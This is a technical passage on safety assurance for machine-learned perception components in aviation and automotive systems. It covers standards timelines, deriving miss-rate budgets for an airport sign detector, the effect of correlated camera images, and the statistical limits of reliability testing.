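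The industry's own standard is behind schedule. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aircraft equipment, are jointly preparing a document on how to develop aircraft systems that contain machine learning and show that they are safe. It is called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. A draft went out for comment in August 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). The committee's slides from that month, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), gave a publication target of June 2026. In early December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the document as a draft, with a target of December 31. Material on worked uses and reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

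The same page describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", unlike other avionics software, which is misleading for frozen networks.

EASA's proposal responds to the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page describes as the first legal framework for AI. The Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that EU law regulates and an outside body must assess. A safety component is one that performs a safety function or whose failure could endanger people or property. High-risk systems need risk management, suitable data, records, human oversight, and adequate accuracy and robustness. The Act applies these requirements to aircraft and cars only indirectly, by requiring EU authorities to take them into account when they write the rules for each sector.

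The 2024 text of the EU AI Act set August 2, 2027 as the date its rules for safety components in regulated products would start to apply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying that date to August 2028 at the latest, so manufacturers need to check which date applies. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 20, 2027, also requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning.

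### A perception part that the analysis called harmless

Road vehicles have three safety standards. ISO 26262 (2018) covers hazards from faults in hardware and software. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, because the system isn't capable enough for the situation or someone misuses it in a foreseeable way. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds methods for AI, such as ways to set requirements for data, and does not replace the other two.

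Under ISO 26262, analysts rate each hazardous event for severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (how easily people can avoid the harm). The combination gives an integrity level from A to D, which determines how rigorous development must be. Combinations below A are labelled QM ("quality management"), which means the normal quality process is enough. Many teams take QM to mean that a part has no bearing on safety.

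Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, show how this reading can hide a hazard. They analyse a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, but only on motorways. In their scenario, the car is on a similar road near a motorway, and a learned perception part wrongly places it on the motorway. The system offers hands-off driving, and the driver accepts. The car then computes the wrong path, leaves its lane and hits something.

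The fault analysis gives this event severity 2 (severe injuries, with survival probable), exposure 2 (low) and controllability 2 (normally controllable), for a combined rating of QM. It describes the event as "not safety relevant" because the driver is responsible for activating the feature only on suitable roads. Raising either exposure or controllability by one step would change the rating to A. The analysis under ISO 21448 uses the same severity and controllability ratings, but because both are above zero, the team must assess the remaining risk.

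Abbaspour and colleagues, who work for the chipmaker Qualcomm, present a worked analysis, not an accident report, and assume for the example that the remaining risk is too high. Their case therefore shows that a QM label can hide a hazard, but not how often it does.

The example also shows a mistake in the function allocation. The driver is assigned the function "check that the road is suitable", but the perception part performs it in practice. The system offers the feature only when that part reports a motorway, so a driver who receives the offer has little reason to doubt it. The analysts gave the perception part a low rating because they relied on the driver to make a check that the design discourages. Whenever a part receives a low rating because someone else will catch its errors, designers should find out what that person would see.

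Abbaspour and colleagues keep the function in the car but require three kinds of sensor (satellite positioning, cameras and radar) to confirm the car's location. At least five times a second, the system must calculate its confidence that the car is on a permitted road. If confidence falls below 0.80, it must alert the driver and start slowing the car within a tenth of a second.

They also require at least 99% of classifications to be correct, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. If each calculation counts as a classification, ten hours contain 5 × 3,600 × 10 = 180,000 of them, and 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 errors. The ten-hour limit is therefore 1,800 times as strict, and a team that checked only accuracy could approve a part that makes far too many errors.

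### Four positions on learned parts in safety functions

Some engineers would keep learned parts out of safety functions altogether. Many safety functions, such as cutting off the fuel when the pressure is too high, are simple, and engineers know how to build and check them without AI. Ladkin (2024) points out in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that it is still an open question how to verify and validate learned parts in safety-critical systems. According to TR 5469, some safety standards explicitly forbid AI. After an accident, a manufacturer that had used a learned part would also have to explain why it took the risk.

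In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, Kindermann (2025), who heads functional safety at a sensor manufacturer, expects that a manufacturer may eventually have to defend leaving out AI that would have prevented an accident. Banning learned parts works for boilers because a switch can measure pressure. It works less well when the hazard is a pedestrian or a temporary sign, which no simple device can recognise. Excluding the learned part may then leave a distracted person as the only protection.

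A second group would allow learned parts behind deterministic protection. If the protection stops every dangerous output, nobody has to know how often the learned part fails, and the safety argument rests on code or hardware that engineers can check. CaMeL and the boiler's pressure switch both work this way. The approach fails when the protection would need the same ability as the learned part. For example, to detect that the network has missed a sign, a monitor would have to find the sign itself or have a map that shows it.

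Pai's approach, which gives the learned part a numerical budget, can deal with missed signs. Designers can see how much the whole system depends on each part, and can accept an imperfect detector when another safeguard compensates. However, the budget is only as good as the evidence that the part meets it, so the approach is practical for an alert that may miss one sign in 100 or 1,000, but much less so for a part whose failure alone could cause a catastrophe.

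People who hold the fourth position question whether the task should be divided into parts. In an end-to-end design, one learned system turns sensor data directly into actions. Bojarski and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, trained a network to steer a car from camera images alone. They argued that such systems would eventually perform better because training optimises performance on the whole task, whereas engineers who divide it up optimise intermediate steps they have chosen, such as finding lane markings. The taxiing system shows how dividing a task can discard useful information. Its detector reduces each image to "sign" or "no sign", so the confirmation rule cannot take into account that one image showed half a sign behind a vehicle. A network that received the whole video could use that information.

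Advocates of end-to-end design can also argue that safety is a property of the whole system. A modular car can crash even when every module meets its specification, because the specifications may be wrong. Passengers care about how often the car crashes, and developers can measure that without dividing the car into modules.

The main difficulty with learning a whole task end to end is the amount of training data it can require. *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2016) shows that in some cases an end-to-end system needs exponentially more training examples than a modular one. As a simplified example, suppose the right action depends on ten yes-or-no facts about a scene, and engineers already know how to combine them. A modular system needs examples of each fact being true and being false, which makes 20 kinds of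 example. A system that learns only from whole scenes might need examples of all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Real networks generalise between scenes, so the gap is usually smaller, but rare combinations are the most likely to be missing from the data.

End-to-end systems are also harder to investigate and repair. If a modular taxiing system fails to brake, engineers can check whether the detector reported the sign. If a single network fails to brake, they may not be able to tell whether it missed the sign or detected it and continued anyway. Some designs reduce this problem by training connected modules together while keeping outputs that people can inspect. *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu et al., 2023) describes one such system, which combines perception, prediction and planning and has inspectable outputs such as the positions of other vehicles. Engineers can check those outputs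 during operation, but retraining the system may change every module, so they have to test all of them again.

The modular design is better for the taxiing system. Every function except sign detection has simple rules, so an end-to-end network would replace several parts that engineers can check with one that they can't. The case for end-to-end design is stronger for city driving, because much of that task has no written rules to preserve. Even there, designers can keep functions with exact rules, such as enforcing a maximum speed or a ban on driving outside the mapped area, in separate deterministic code.

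## Turning a safety target into a requirement on a learned part

The designers of the taxiing system decided that only the sign detector should be learned, so they have to specify how often it may be wrong. That limit should depend on the harm a missing alert could do. Pai starts with the severity of a missing alert and derives, in order, a target for the whole system, the learned component's share of that target, a limit for each sign, and a limit for each camera image. The last step relies on an assumption that successive camera images don't satisfy.

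### From severity to a limit for each sign

Assessors rate a missing alert as "minor". US aviation guidance uses this label for failures that slightly reduce safety margins, cause passengers some physical discomfort or add a little to the crew's work. The target for a minor failure is an average of no more than one in 1,000 flight hours. A missing alert is minor only because the pilot still looks for signs and slows down near them. If pilots stopped doing so, a missing alert would be more serious and the target would have to be stricter.

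The assessors then divide the target using a fault tree. They add the probabilities of failures that can each cause the event alone (a close approximation when the probabilities are small) and multiply those of independent failures that must coincide to cause it. The taxiing system is a single chain from the camera to the cockpit, so a failure in any link can cause a missing alert, and the links' failure probabilities must add up to no more than the target. The target of 1 in 1,000 per hour comes to 4 in 1,000 over an average four-hour flight. The assessors allot a tenth of that, 4 in 10,000 per flight, to the learned component and the rest to failures elsewhere, such as a fault in the flight warning system.

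An aircraft passes an average of two no-entry signs per flight, so the limit is one missed sign in 5,000. Pai states this limit per taxi operation, which is equivalent if the aircraft passes one sign on the way to the runway and one on the way back. An airline whose aircraft passed six signs per flight would need a limit three times as strict.

*Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024) sets these figures. Pai keeps them but counts a missed sign as a malfunction of the alert rather than a loss, in the same category as a false alert. The target is the same for loss and malfunction, but missed signs and false alerts together must now stay within it.

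### From each sign to each image

Developers train and score a network on single images, so they need a limit for each image. The detector processes 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign, and the confirmation rule triggers an alert if at least six contain a detection. The system therefore misses the sign if the network misses it in seven or more images.

Pai treats each image as a separate trial with the same probability $p$ of a miss, like 12 tosses of a biased coin. The number of misses then follows a binomial distribution, and the probability of missing the sign is

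$$\Pr(\text{sign missed}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{12-i}.$$

The term $\binom{12}{i}$ is the number of ways to choose which $i$ of the 12 images the network misses. If it misses 10% of images, the probability of exactly seven misses is

$$792 \times 0.1^7 \times 0.9^5 \approx 0.000047.$$

Eight or more misses add about 0.000003, for a total of 0.00005, a quarter of the 0.0002 limit for each sign. The total reaches the limit when the network misses about 12.4% of images. Pai requires a miss rate of at most 10% in testing and 12.4% in service, and the difference allows for error in the test result.

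The per-image limit depends heavily on the confirmation rule. The network could miss about 17% of images if the rule required five detections, but only about 8% if it required seven. According to Pai, the original case study required five detections and allowed the network to miss 19% of images. It based this figure on a Poisson distribution, while acknowledging that the binomial would be more precise. The Poisson distribution approximates the binomial well when misses are rare, which they aren't at 19%. With those settings, the binomial formula gives a probability of about 4 in 10,000 of missing each sign, twice the limit.

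### When one cause spoils every image

The binomial formula requires the misses to be independent, meaning that a miss in one image does not make a miss in the next more likely. But the 12 images cover little more than a second and show the same sign in the same light from nearly the same angle. If the network misses the sign in the first image because the paint is faded, it will probably miss it in the twelfth for the same reason. Pai concedes that the images are correlated and that the detector's answers are therefore not independent.

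In the worst case, the network misses 10% of signs in all 12 of their images and detects the other 90% in every image. It then misses the sign in 10% of images, which exactly meets the per-image requirement. But it also misses 10% of signs entirely, which is 500 times the limit.

To estimate what happens between these extremes, suppose each sign has its own miss rate, low for clear signs and high for obscured ones. In the table below, these rates average 10% and follow a beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1. The more the rates vary from sign to sign, the more strongly misses are correlated across images of the same sign.

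| Correlation between images of a sign | Chance of missing the sign | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.005% | A quarter of it |
| 0.01 | 0.018% | Just under it |
| 0.1 | 0.8% | 40 times |
| 1 (all hits or all misses) | 10% | 500 times |

A correlation of only 0.01 removes nearly all of the safety margin, and images taken a tenth of a second apart are likely to be far more correlated than that.

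The system can miss too many signs even when the network is well within the per-image limit. Suppose that 2% of signs are obscured, and that the network misses 80% of images of those signs but only 2% of images of the others. It misses 3.6% of images overall, about a third of the per-image limit. But it will almost always fail to confirm the obscured signs, so the system will miss about one sign in 50, which is 100 times the per-sign limit.

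The per-image rate can also be too strict. If a network misses each sign in the five most distant images but detects it in the other seven, it fails on 42% of images, far more than Pai allows, but the system never misses a sign.

Road tests confirm that the chance of detecting a sign changes during an approach. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes a car approaching a stop sign partly hidden by a person. At 10 miles per hour, the detector's confidence was high at first but dropped as the car got closer. Detection depended strongly on distance, so a single value of $p$ describes the approach poorly even without correlation.

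Assuming that errors are independent can make a design look far safer than it is. In a scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car approaches a stopped vehicle. The car's tracking software loses the vehicle after the detector misses it in nine consecutive images, and five more consecutive misses lead to a crash. If the detector missed the vehicle in 10% of images, and each miss were independent, the chance of missing it in all 14 images of any given run would be 1 in 100 trillion. That figure is not credible, because a single cause, such as glare on the stopped vehicle, could produce the whole run.

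### Why the requirement has to include a limit for each sign

Pai defends the binomial model by saying it is only for setting requirements. To verify them, a team has to test the finished component on realistic, correlated sequences of images. Pai also argues that random misses lie between the best case, in which the network is always right, and the worst, in which it is wrong on every image. A detector verified against the requirements should therefore meet the safety target, even if its errors are not random.

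This defence works because Pai's requirements include the limit of 2 in 10,000 for each sign. A detector that meets that limit is safe enough however its misses are distributed, but one that meets only the 10% limit for images may not be. The team therefore has to test the whole component, including the confirmation rule, and count missed signs as well as missed images. During development, engineers can still use the per-image limit to compare networks quickly and decide which are worth testing on complete approaches.

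Pai also proposes a limit of 18.7% on the share of images that the network misses in each group of 12. The limit is the permitted 10% miss rate plus one standard deviation, and it allows two misses per group. It should not be a pass-or-fail rule for each sign, because a network with independent misses at the 10% rate would break it for about 11% of signs. Counting violations would also fail to reveal the most dangerous clustering, since a network that missed the same 10% of signs in every image would break the limit for only 10% of signs. The team can detect clustering more directly by counting how often a sign has seven or more misses.

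A test looks much smaller when its size is counted in signs instead of images. A set of 12,000 images showing 1,000 signs 12 times each contains only 1,000 separate approaches, and fewer if many are to the same sign. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, encountered this problem with detectors that find cars using lidar, which measures distance with laser light. When they counted whole recordings instead of frames, neither of two widely used public datasets was large enough to show that a detector met any of the limits they considered.

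Some learned parts have no useful equivalent of the per-image limit. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated delivery vehicle that learns to steer by trial and error. Engineers can't easily label one steering command as safe or unsafe, because its effect depends on the commands that follow. The requirements therefore apply to a whole mission. For example, the vehicle must reach its destination with probability at least 0.6 and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones.

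### How the pilot's task sets the detector's

The 12 images are a consequence of giving the braking to the pilot. If the detector can first recognise a sign from a distance $R$, the time available for detection is

$$t_{\text{detect}} = \frac{R - v\,t_{\text{react}} - v^2/2a}{v},$$

where $v$ is the aircraft's speed, $t_{\text{react}}$ the pilot's reaction time and $a$ the deceleration. With the values that Pai takes from Dmitriev and colleagues (85 metres, 30 knots, 3 seconds and 6 metres per second squared), this gives the 1.2 seconds already listed in the table of functions and modes. Twelve images in that time means about ten per second.

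The table below shows how the result changes with speed and with who applies the brakes. The automatic case assumes the brakes act immediately.

| Who brakes | Time for detection | Images at ten per second | Distance to the sign when time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, reacting in 3 seconds | 1.2 seconds | 12 | 66 metres |
| Pilot, reacting in 4 seconds | 0.2 seconds | 2 | 82 metres |
| Pilot, reacting in 3 seconds at half the speed | 7.4 seconds | 74 | 28 metres |
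| Automation | 4.2 seconds | 42 | 20 metres |

If the pilot takes one second longer to react than assumed, the detector has time for only two images, which is too few to confirm a sign. No improvement in the network's accuracy at that range can make up for the lost time. The requirement therefore has to include the pilot's reaction time as well as the miss rate, and the designers have to measure that time with real crews. Boeing's safety assessment of the 737 MAX also relied on pilots responding within a few seconds, but one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds.

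The pilot's reaction time also makes the network's task harder. With a pilot braking, the detector has to recognise a sign while it is between 66 and 85 metres away. With automatic braking, the detector has until the aircraft is 20 metres from the sign, where the sign looks more than four times as wide as at 85 metres. Slowing the aircraft has a similar effect and needs no new technology.

Errors are more serious, however, when the system brakes automatically, so the limit for each sign should be stricter. Suppose the assessors made it 100 times stricter, 2 in a million, and required detections in at least half of the 42 images. The binomial formula would allow the network to miss about 19% of images, compared with 12.4% for the alert. A less accurate network would seem acceptable for a more dangerous task, only because the formula treats 30 more images of the same sign as 30 independent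 chances to recognise it.

### False alerts, unusual inputs and drift

Pai leaves false detections for later work, but a rough calculation gives a possible limit for them. During 20 minutes of taxiing, the detector processes about 1,000 groups of 12 images, nearly all of them without a no-entry sign. Suppose false alerts have the same limit as missed signs, 4 in every 10,000 flights. The probability of a false alert in each group must then be at most 4 in 10 million. If the errors are independent, the network may falsely detect a sign in no more than about 2.8% of images. This is stricter than the 10% limit on misses because the aircraft passes only two signs per flight but has about 1,000 opportunities for a false alert.

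False detections can be as persistent as misses. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a car whose tracking software reported a non-existent object about 25 metres ahead for 19 seconds, or 39 consecutive frames. An equally persistent false sign would satisfy a rule that requires six detections in 12 images.

The requirement needs a limit on missed signs and a limit on false alerts, and the same network and threshold have to meet both. Reducing one kind of error can increase the other. Lowering the confirmation threshold from six detections to five would make missed signs less likely but false alerts about 30 times as frequent at the 2.8% rate. Patel and Jung found a similar conflict when they rejected uncertain detections to reduce false ones. Some settings still met the limit on false detections in new conditions, but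 only by also rejecting most of the correct detections.

The 10% limit also doesn't distinguish between ordinary images and unusual ones, such as those taken through a dirty lens. Pai suggests dividing the 12.4% limit between ordinary errors and errors caused by abnormal inputs, but leaves the method for future work. The division would stop a team from using the whole allowance on errors in ordinary images.

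If conditions change after the system enters service, a small drop in the network's accuracy can make the system miss many more signs. If the share of missed images doubles from 10% to 20%, the binomial formula gives a 78-fold increase in missed signs, to about 1 in 250. Snow on the signs or a move to an airport with older signs could cause such a drop in accuracy.

A system can also meet a limit on average and still be dangerous in some conditions. Suppose an aircraft encounters 5% of its signs in fog, and the system misses 0.3% of those and 0.005% of the rest. The overall miss rate is just under the limit of 0.02%, but the rate in fog is 15 times the limit, and fog is also when the pilot is most likely to miss the sign. The National Academies recommend setting accuracy targets for each scenario, with lower error rates where mistakes would do more harm. Patel and Jung go further by requiring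 a new test in each condition. When they counted individual frames, some settings that had met a limit in clear weather or at short range failed to meet it in rain or at long range.

### A budget for each encounter on the road

Carmakers have the same problem and get even less help from the driver. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind a BMW system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres per hour while the driver looks away from the road. The paper points out that ISO 21448 suggests dividing a vehicle's risk target among its components but is vague about how. ISO/PAS 8800, the standard for AI in vehicles, assumes someone has already done it.

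Their target for the whole vehicle is to cause fewer injuries than human drivers would in the same conditions. They divide this among hazardous scenarios. In one example, with figures simplified for explanation, the car ahead steers around a vehicle that is partly blocking the lane. This happens once in every 50 hours of driving, the automated car always collides if it doesn't react, and one collision in ten is fatal. If the scenario may cause no more than one fatal accident in a billion hours, the highest permitted probability of failing to react is

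$$p = \frac{10^{-9}}{0.02 \times 1 \times 0.1} = 5 \times 10^{-7},$$

or one failure in two million encounters. This is 400 times as strict as the limit for each no-entry sign, largely because nobody is watching the road. Where a driver stays alert and can correct small errors, Werling and colleagues consider a much looser limit, such as one failure to keep the lane in every 1,000 hours.

They measure the distance at which each sensor has located the obstacle accurately enough for the car to react, rather than converting the limit for each encounter into a limit for each image. This distinguishes a slightly late detection from a missed one, which a pass-or-fail count would treat as the same failure. In the taxiing example, an aircraft that confirms a sign at 60 metres is too close to stop in time, but it would pass the sign at about 17 knots instead of 30.

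Both methods combine imperfect observations to get a more reliable result. Pai combines successive images from one camera. Werling and colleagues combine a camera, radar and lidar, and the vehicle brakes when at least two of the three detect an obstacle. In another of their examples, the three sensors miss a pedestrian in zero, one and two of 1,000 encounters, respectively. After allowing for the limited data, they estimate that the combination would fail about once in 90,000 encounters if the sensors fail independently. Independence is a more reasonable assumption for sensors that work on different physical principles than for images taken a tenth of a second apart, although heavy rain, for example, could still affect all three sensors.

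The road method can also make the pilot's contribution explicit. Pai includes it only in the "minor" severity rating. Applying the formula from Werling and colleagues to the taxiing system, with two signs in a four-hour flight and an invented figure of 1 in 100 for signs that the pilot misses, gives

$$0.5 \times 0.0002 \times 0.01 = 10^{-6}$$

missed signs per flight hour that neither the pilot nor the detector catches, or one in a million hours. This again assumes that the two fail independently, which fog would prevent. But if pilots came to rely on the alert and missed one sign in ten, the rate would rise tenfold without any change in the detector.

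## Testing whether a learned part meets its failure budget

The taxiing system's budget allows the learned component to miss at most 2 signs in every 10,000. To find out whether a network meets this limit, developers have to show it signs and count how many it misses. Stricter limits require more signs, and no practical test is long enough for the strictest limits in aviation.

### What a test without failures proves

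Suppose a part fails with probability $p$ in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through $n$ trials without failing is $(1-p)^n$. Testers want a part that is right at the limit to have only a 5% chance of a perfect score, so they set this expression equal to 0.05 and solve for $n$:

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. A limit of 0.0002 requires about 15,000 sign encounters. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each making three flights a day and passing two signs per flight, would reach that number in 25 days with the detector running but its alerts switched off. A limit of one failure in a billion hours requires 3 billion hours, which would take one aircraft 342,000 years, or 10,000 aircraft 34 years of flying without a break.

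When engineers say that such a test supports the limit "with 95% confidence", the phrase means that a part worse than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. It does not mean that this part has a 95% chance of meeting the limit, because that chance also depends on how plausible it was before the test that the part would meet it.

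A test that allows no failures also rejects many parts that meet their budget. A detector that misses 1 sign in 10,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 15,000 encounters without a miss. A detector would need a miss rate about 28 times lower than the limit to have a 90% chance of passing.

Testers can allow some failures if they lengthen the test. They choose $n$ so that a part at the limit would have only a 5% chance of failing that few times. For one permitted failure, this gives $np \approx 4.74$ instead of 3:

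| Missed signs allowed | Encounters needed | Highest miss rate that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15,000 | None missed |
| 1 | 23,700 | 1 in 23,700 |
| 2 | 31,500 | 1 in 15,700 |
| 5 | 52,600 | 1 in 10,500 |
| 10 | 84,800 | 1 in 8,500 |

Allowing one failure therefore adds about 8,700 encounters to the test. In the longest of these tests, the detector that misses 1 sign in 10,000 passes 77% of the time. However, the team has to choose the length in advance. If it plans for 15,000 encounters and extends the test to 23,700 only after seeing a miss, a detector at the limit gets two chances to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%.

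### Why testing alone can't show the lowest failure rates

Two papers from 1993 set out the limits of this kind of evidence for software in general. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, testers would wait 1.14 million years for one copy to fail, or 114 years for the first failure among 10,000 copies running at once.

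They also examined a popular shortcut, in which developers fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure probability fell from 0.98 per input to less than 0.001 as developers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 bugs, but finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs and that testers can run quickly. If a system handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing are enough. The sign detector benefits from this because an aircraft passes a sign only about once every two hours of flight. A computer could replay 15,000 approaches of 1.2 seconds each in five hours, but someone would first have to record them.

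Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They used Bayesian inference, which starts with a degree of belief and updates it as evidence arrives. For an observer who starts with no relevant knowledge, the probability that a system will run for another $t$ hours after $t_0$ hours without a failure is

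$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance that it will fail within the next 1,000 hours. An observer who wants even odds that it will run for a billion more hours without failing must either watch it do so for a billion hours first or start with strong grounds for believing it is that reliable.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at its most demanding level, but acknowledges that extremely high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way. Ladkin adds that statistical evaluation of safety software is controversial, and that the standard's other techniques can't handle software whose internal workings engineers can't analyse.

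These limits apply to targets such as one failure in a billion hours. The sign detector's target is much looser, and a test of 15,000 encounters is expensive but possible.

### Adding evidence from outside the test

The main reply to Littlewood and Strigini is that engineers usually know something before a test begins. This knowledge is hard to express without adding assumptions. An assessor may have grounds for saying "I am 90% sure that this part is ten times better than the limit", but not for specifying a full probability distribution. Conservative Bayesian inference uses the least favourable distribution consistent with the partial statement. If the test produces no failures, that distribution places the remaining 10% of doubt just above the limit, where a bad part is hardest to distinguish from an acceptable one.

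Let $\theta$ be the assessor's prior confidence that the failure probability is no higher than some goal $g$, which is stricter than the limit $p$. To be 95% sure afterwards that the part is within the limit, the testers need approximately

$$n \approx \frac{1}{p-g}\,\ln\!\left(19 \times \frac{1-\theta}{\theta}\right)$$

trials without a failure. The 19 is the ratio of 95% to 5%. For the sign detector, with $g$ set at a tenth of the limit, 90% prior confidence reduces the test to about 4,200 encounters. With 50% it is 16,400, and with 10% it is 28,600, nearly twice as long as the ordinary test. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for driverless cars. The ordinary calculation requires 275 million miles without a death to show that a car is as safe as a human driver. An assessor who was already 90% sure that the car was 100 times safer would need 69 million, and one who was only 10%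 sure would need 476 million.

The saving depends on how well the prior confidence is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that confidence on simple, conventionally verified safety subsystems that back up the learned software. A good track record helps less than one might expect. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if $n$ earlier products of the same method all succeeded, an observer with no other knowledge should expect the next one to succeed with probability $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Ten successful detectors would justify about 92% confidence in the eleventh, if someone had shown that all ten met a similar limit.

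A small chance that a safety analysis is wrong can account for most of the risk. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, imagines that 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident probability of at most one in 10 million flights, but that the other 10% have one in 100. A passenger on a new model then faces a risk of about one in 1,000, almost all of it from the models whose safety analysis was wrong. The risk falls as the model accumulates flights without surprises, and rises after a failure. In one comparison by Zhao and colleagues, a single death raised the required mileage to 3.9 billion miles under the conservative method, compared with 1.15 billion for an assessor who began by treating all failure rates as equally likely.

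Simulation is another way to get more trials. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested open-source driving software in simulation and on a test track. The software demonstrated only 6 of 14 driving skills and crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The tests also revealed previously unknown unsafe situations. Simulated failures are useful because engineers can reproduce them on a track, but a simulated pass is weaker evidence because it assumes that the simulator includes whatever would make the part fail in reality. For example, a simulated airport with clean signs can't reveal that the detector fails on faded paint.

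Importance sampling reduces the number of trials needed by testing more often in conditions where failures are likely, then weighting the results by how often those conditions occur in service. Suppose that 5% of sign encounters happen in fog and that the detector misses signs only in fog. It can miss 0.4% of signs in fog and still meet the overall limit of 0.0002, since 0.05 × 0.004 = 0.0002. The team then needs about 750 foggy encounters without a miss instead of 15,000 mixed ones. This assumes that the team knows both where the failures are and how common fog is. If 10% of encounters were foggy, the same 750 would support only a limit of 0.0004, which is twice as high. If the detector also missed signs in low sun, tests run only in fog would not reveal those misses.

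Engineers can prove some properties of small networks without testing them. The collision-avoidance network that Julian and colleagues trained takes a few numbers as input, such as the distance to another aircraft, so engineers can state a rule about a range of distances and speeds, and a program can check it for every input in that range. No such rule defines a no-entry sign in an image. Engineers can sometimes prove that a slight change to the pixels of a given image won't change the answer, but the National Academies report that these methods don't scale to large networks. Engineers therefore have to rely mostly on testing to show that a large network meets its failure budget. Littlewood and Strigini also point out that a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, so it depends on that description being accurate.

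### The question that 26,393 images answer

Pai gives a different sample size for the sign detector, 26,393 independent images. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a measured average is likely to be from the true one. For a tolerance $\epsilon$ and a permitted probability $\delta$ of exceeding it, the number of samples needed is

$$\eta \geq \frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

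Pai sets $\delta$ at 0.001 and $\epsilon$ at 0.012, which is half the gap between the per-image limits for testing (10%) and service (12.4%). With 26,393 independent images, the measured miss rate will almost certainly be within 1.2 percentage points of the true rate.

That is useful for checking the per-image limit, but 1.2 percentage points is 60 times the limit for each sign. Measuring the rate of missed signs to within 0.01 percentage points with the same formula would take about 380 million encounters. The formula requires so many samples because it holds for any distribution and does not use the low expected miss rate. Pai acknowledges that it is pessimistic. A standard approximation that assumes a miss rate near 10% would need only about 6,800 images.

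The 15,000 encounters test only whether the whole component misses too many signs. Collecting 26,393 images at 12 per approach would not be enough for this test, because the images would cover only about 2,200 approaches. Even if the component confirmed every sign, the result would support a limit of only about 1 miss in 730 approaches, which is nearly seven times too loose. Hoeffding's inequality would not apply to those images either, because it requires independent samples and images from the same approach are not independent.

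### How good test results can mislead

All of these calculations assume that the test resembles service, but often it doesn't. This mismatch is called distribution shift, and the National Academies distinguish three causes: the training data may miss part of the operating domain, simulated data may differ from reality, or rare cases may become more common. A team can check for the first and third by comparing how often each condition appears in the test and in service records. To find differences that nobody thought to list, it can train a second network to tell test images from service images. If that network can still tell them apart on images left out of its training, the two sets differ, and engineers can look for the reason.

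A large test can also contain few distinct scenes. Suppose the 15,000 encounters come from 120 signs at three airports, or 125 per sign. If results for the same sign have a correlation of 0.1, a common rule of thumb divides the sample size by 1 + 124 × 0.1 = 13.4, leaving the equivalent of about 1,100 independent encounters. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, note that small departures from independence can significantly change the conclusions of conservative Bayesian inference. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that more successes can even reduce a cautious assessor's confidence when the other evidence is weak. A mediocre part could also produce a long run of successes if all the tests were alike. The team should therefore count signs and airports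 as well as encounters, and test the detector at airports that contributed no training images. If it does much worse there, the original scenes were less varied than the test assumed.

A high miss rate in fog may not show in the average, so the team has to report each important condition separately, with its own number of trials. If fog accounts for 5% of encounters, a random test of 15,000 includes only about 750 in fog. Even with no misses, 750 encounters support a limit of only 1 in 250 in fog. To show that the detector meets the full limit in fog, the team needs 15,000 foggy encounters.

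The inputs can also change after a sound test, for example when signs age or an airline adds new routes. The crew can't reliably report missed signs, because they may have missed them too, but after each flight the airline can compare the recorded alerts with the aircraft's track and a map of permanent signs. If a fleet passes 600 signs a day, a detector at its limit should miss about one every eight days. If the miss rate rose tenfold, ten days of records would show about 12 misses instead of one.

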